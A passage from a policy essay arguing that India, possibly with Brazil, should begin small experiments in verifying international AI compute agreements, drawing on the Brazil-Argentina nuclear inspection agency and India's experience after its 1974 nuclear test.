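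Delay also makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, in three years a single H100 could train a model of the same ability in less time than 16 of them need today. Inspectors who can find a cluster of 16 chips would not be able to find every individual chip.

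Early work has drawbacks too. Methods designed for today's data centres may be useless by the time anyone signs a treaty, and an unproven test could reassure governments that should be worried. A country with as few testers as India might prefer to have them test models already on sale. These drawbacks are reasons to start with small experiments rather than to wait. India has thousands of idle chips in its subsidised programme and could let researchers use some of them to find out how well outsiders can tell training from ordinary use, and how easily an operator can fool them.

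Brazil's experience suggests that middle-income countries need not wait for the great powers to act. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, which had both pursued secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in which Argentine inspectors check Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. The IAEA later built its own arrangements with the two countries around that agency. India and Brazil could try similar inspections at a few data centres, at little cost and without American or Chinese permission.

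India has a particular reason not to wait for a crisis. After its 1974 nuclear test, supplier countries quickly wrote export rules without India and largely against it, and India needed 34 years to get an exception. If an AI disaster forced governments to agree within months, they would probably start from whatever draft was ready. The fullest current draft gives the United States and China a veto each and lets India make suggestions.
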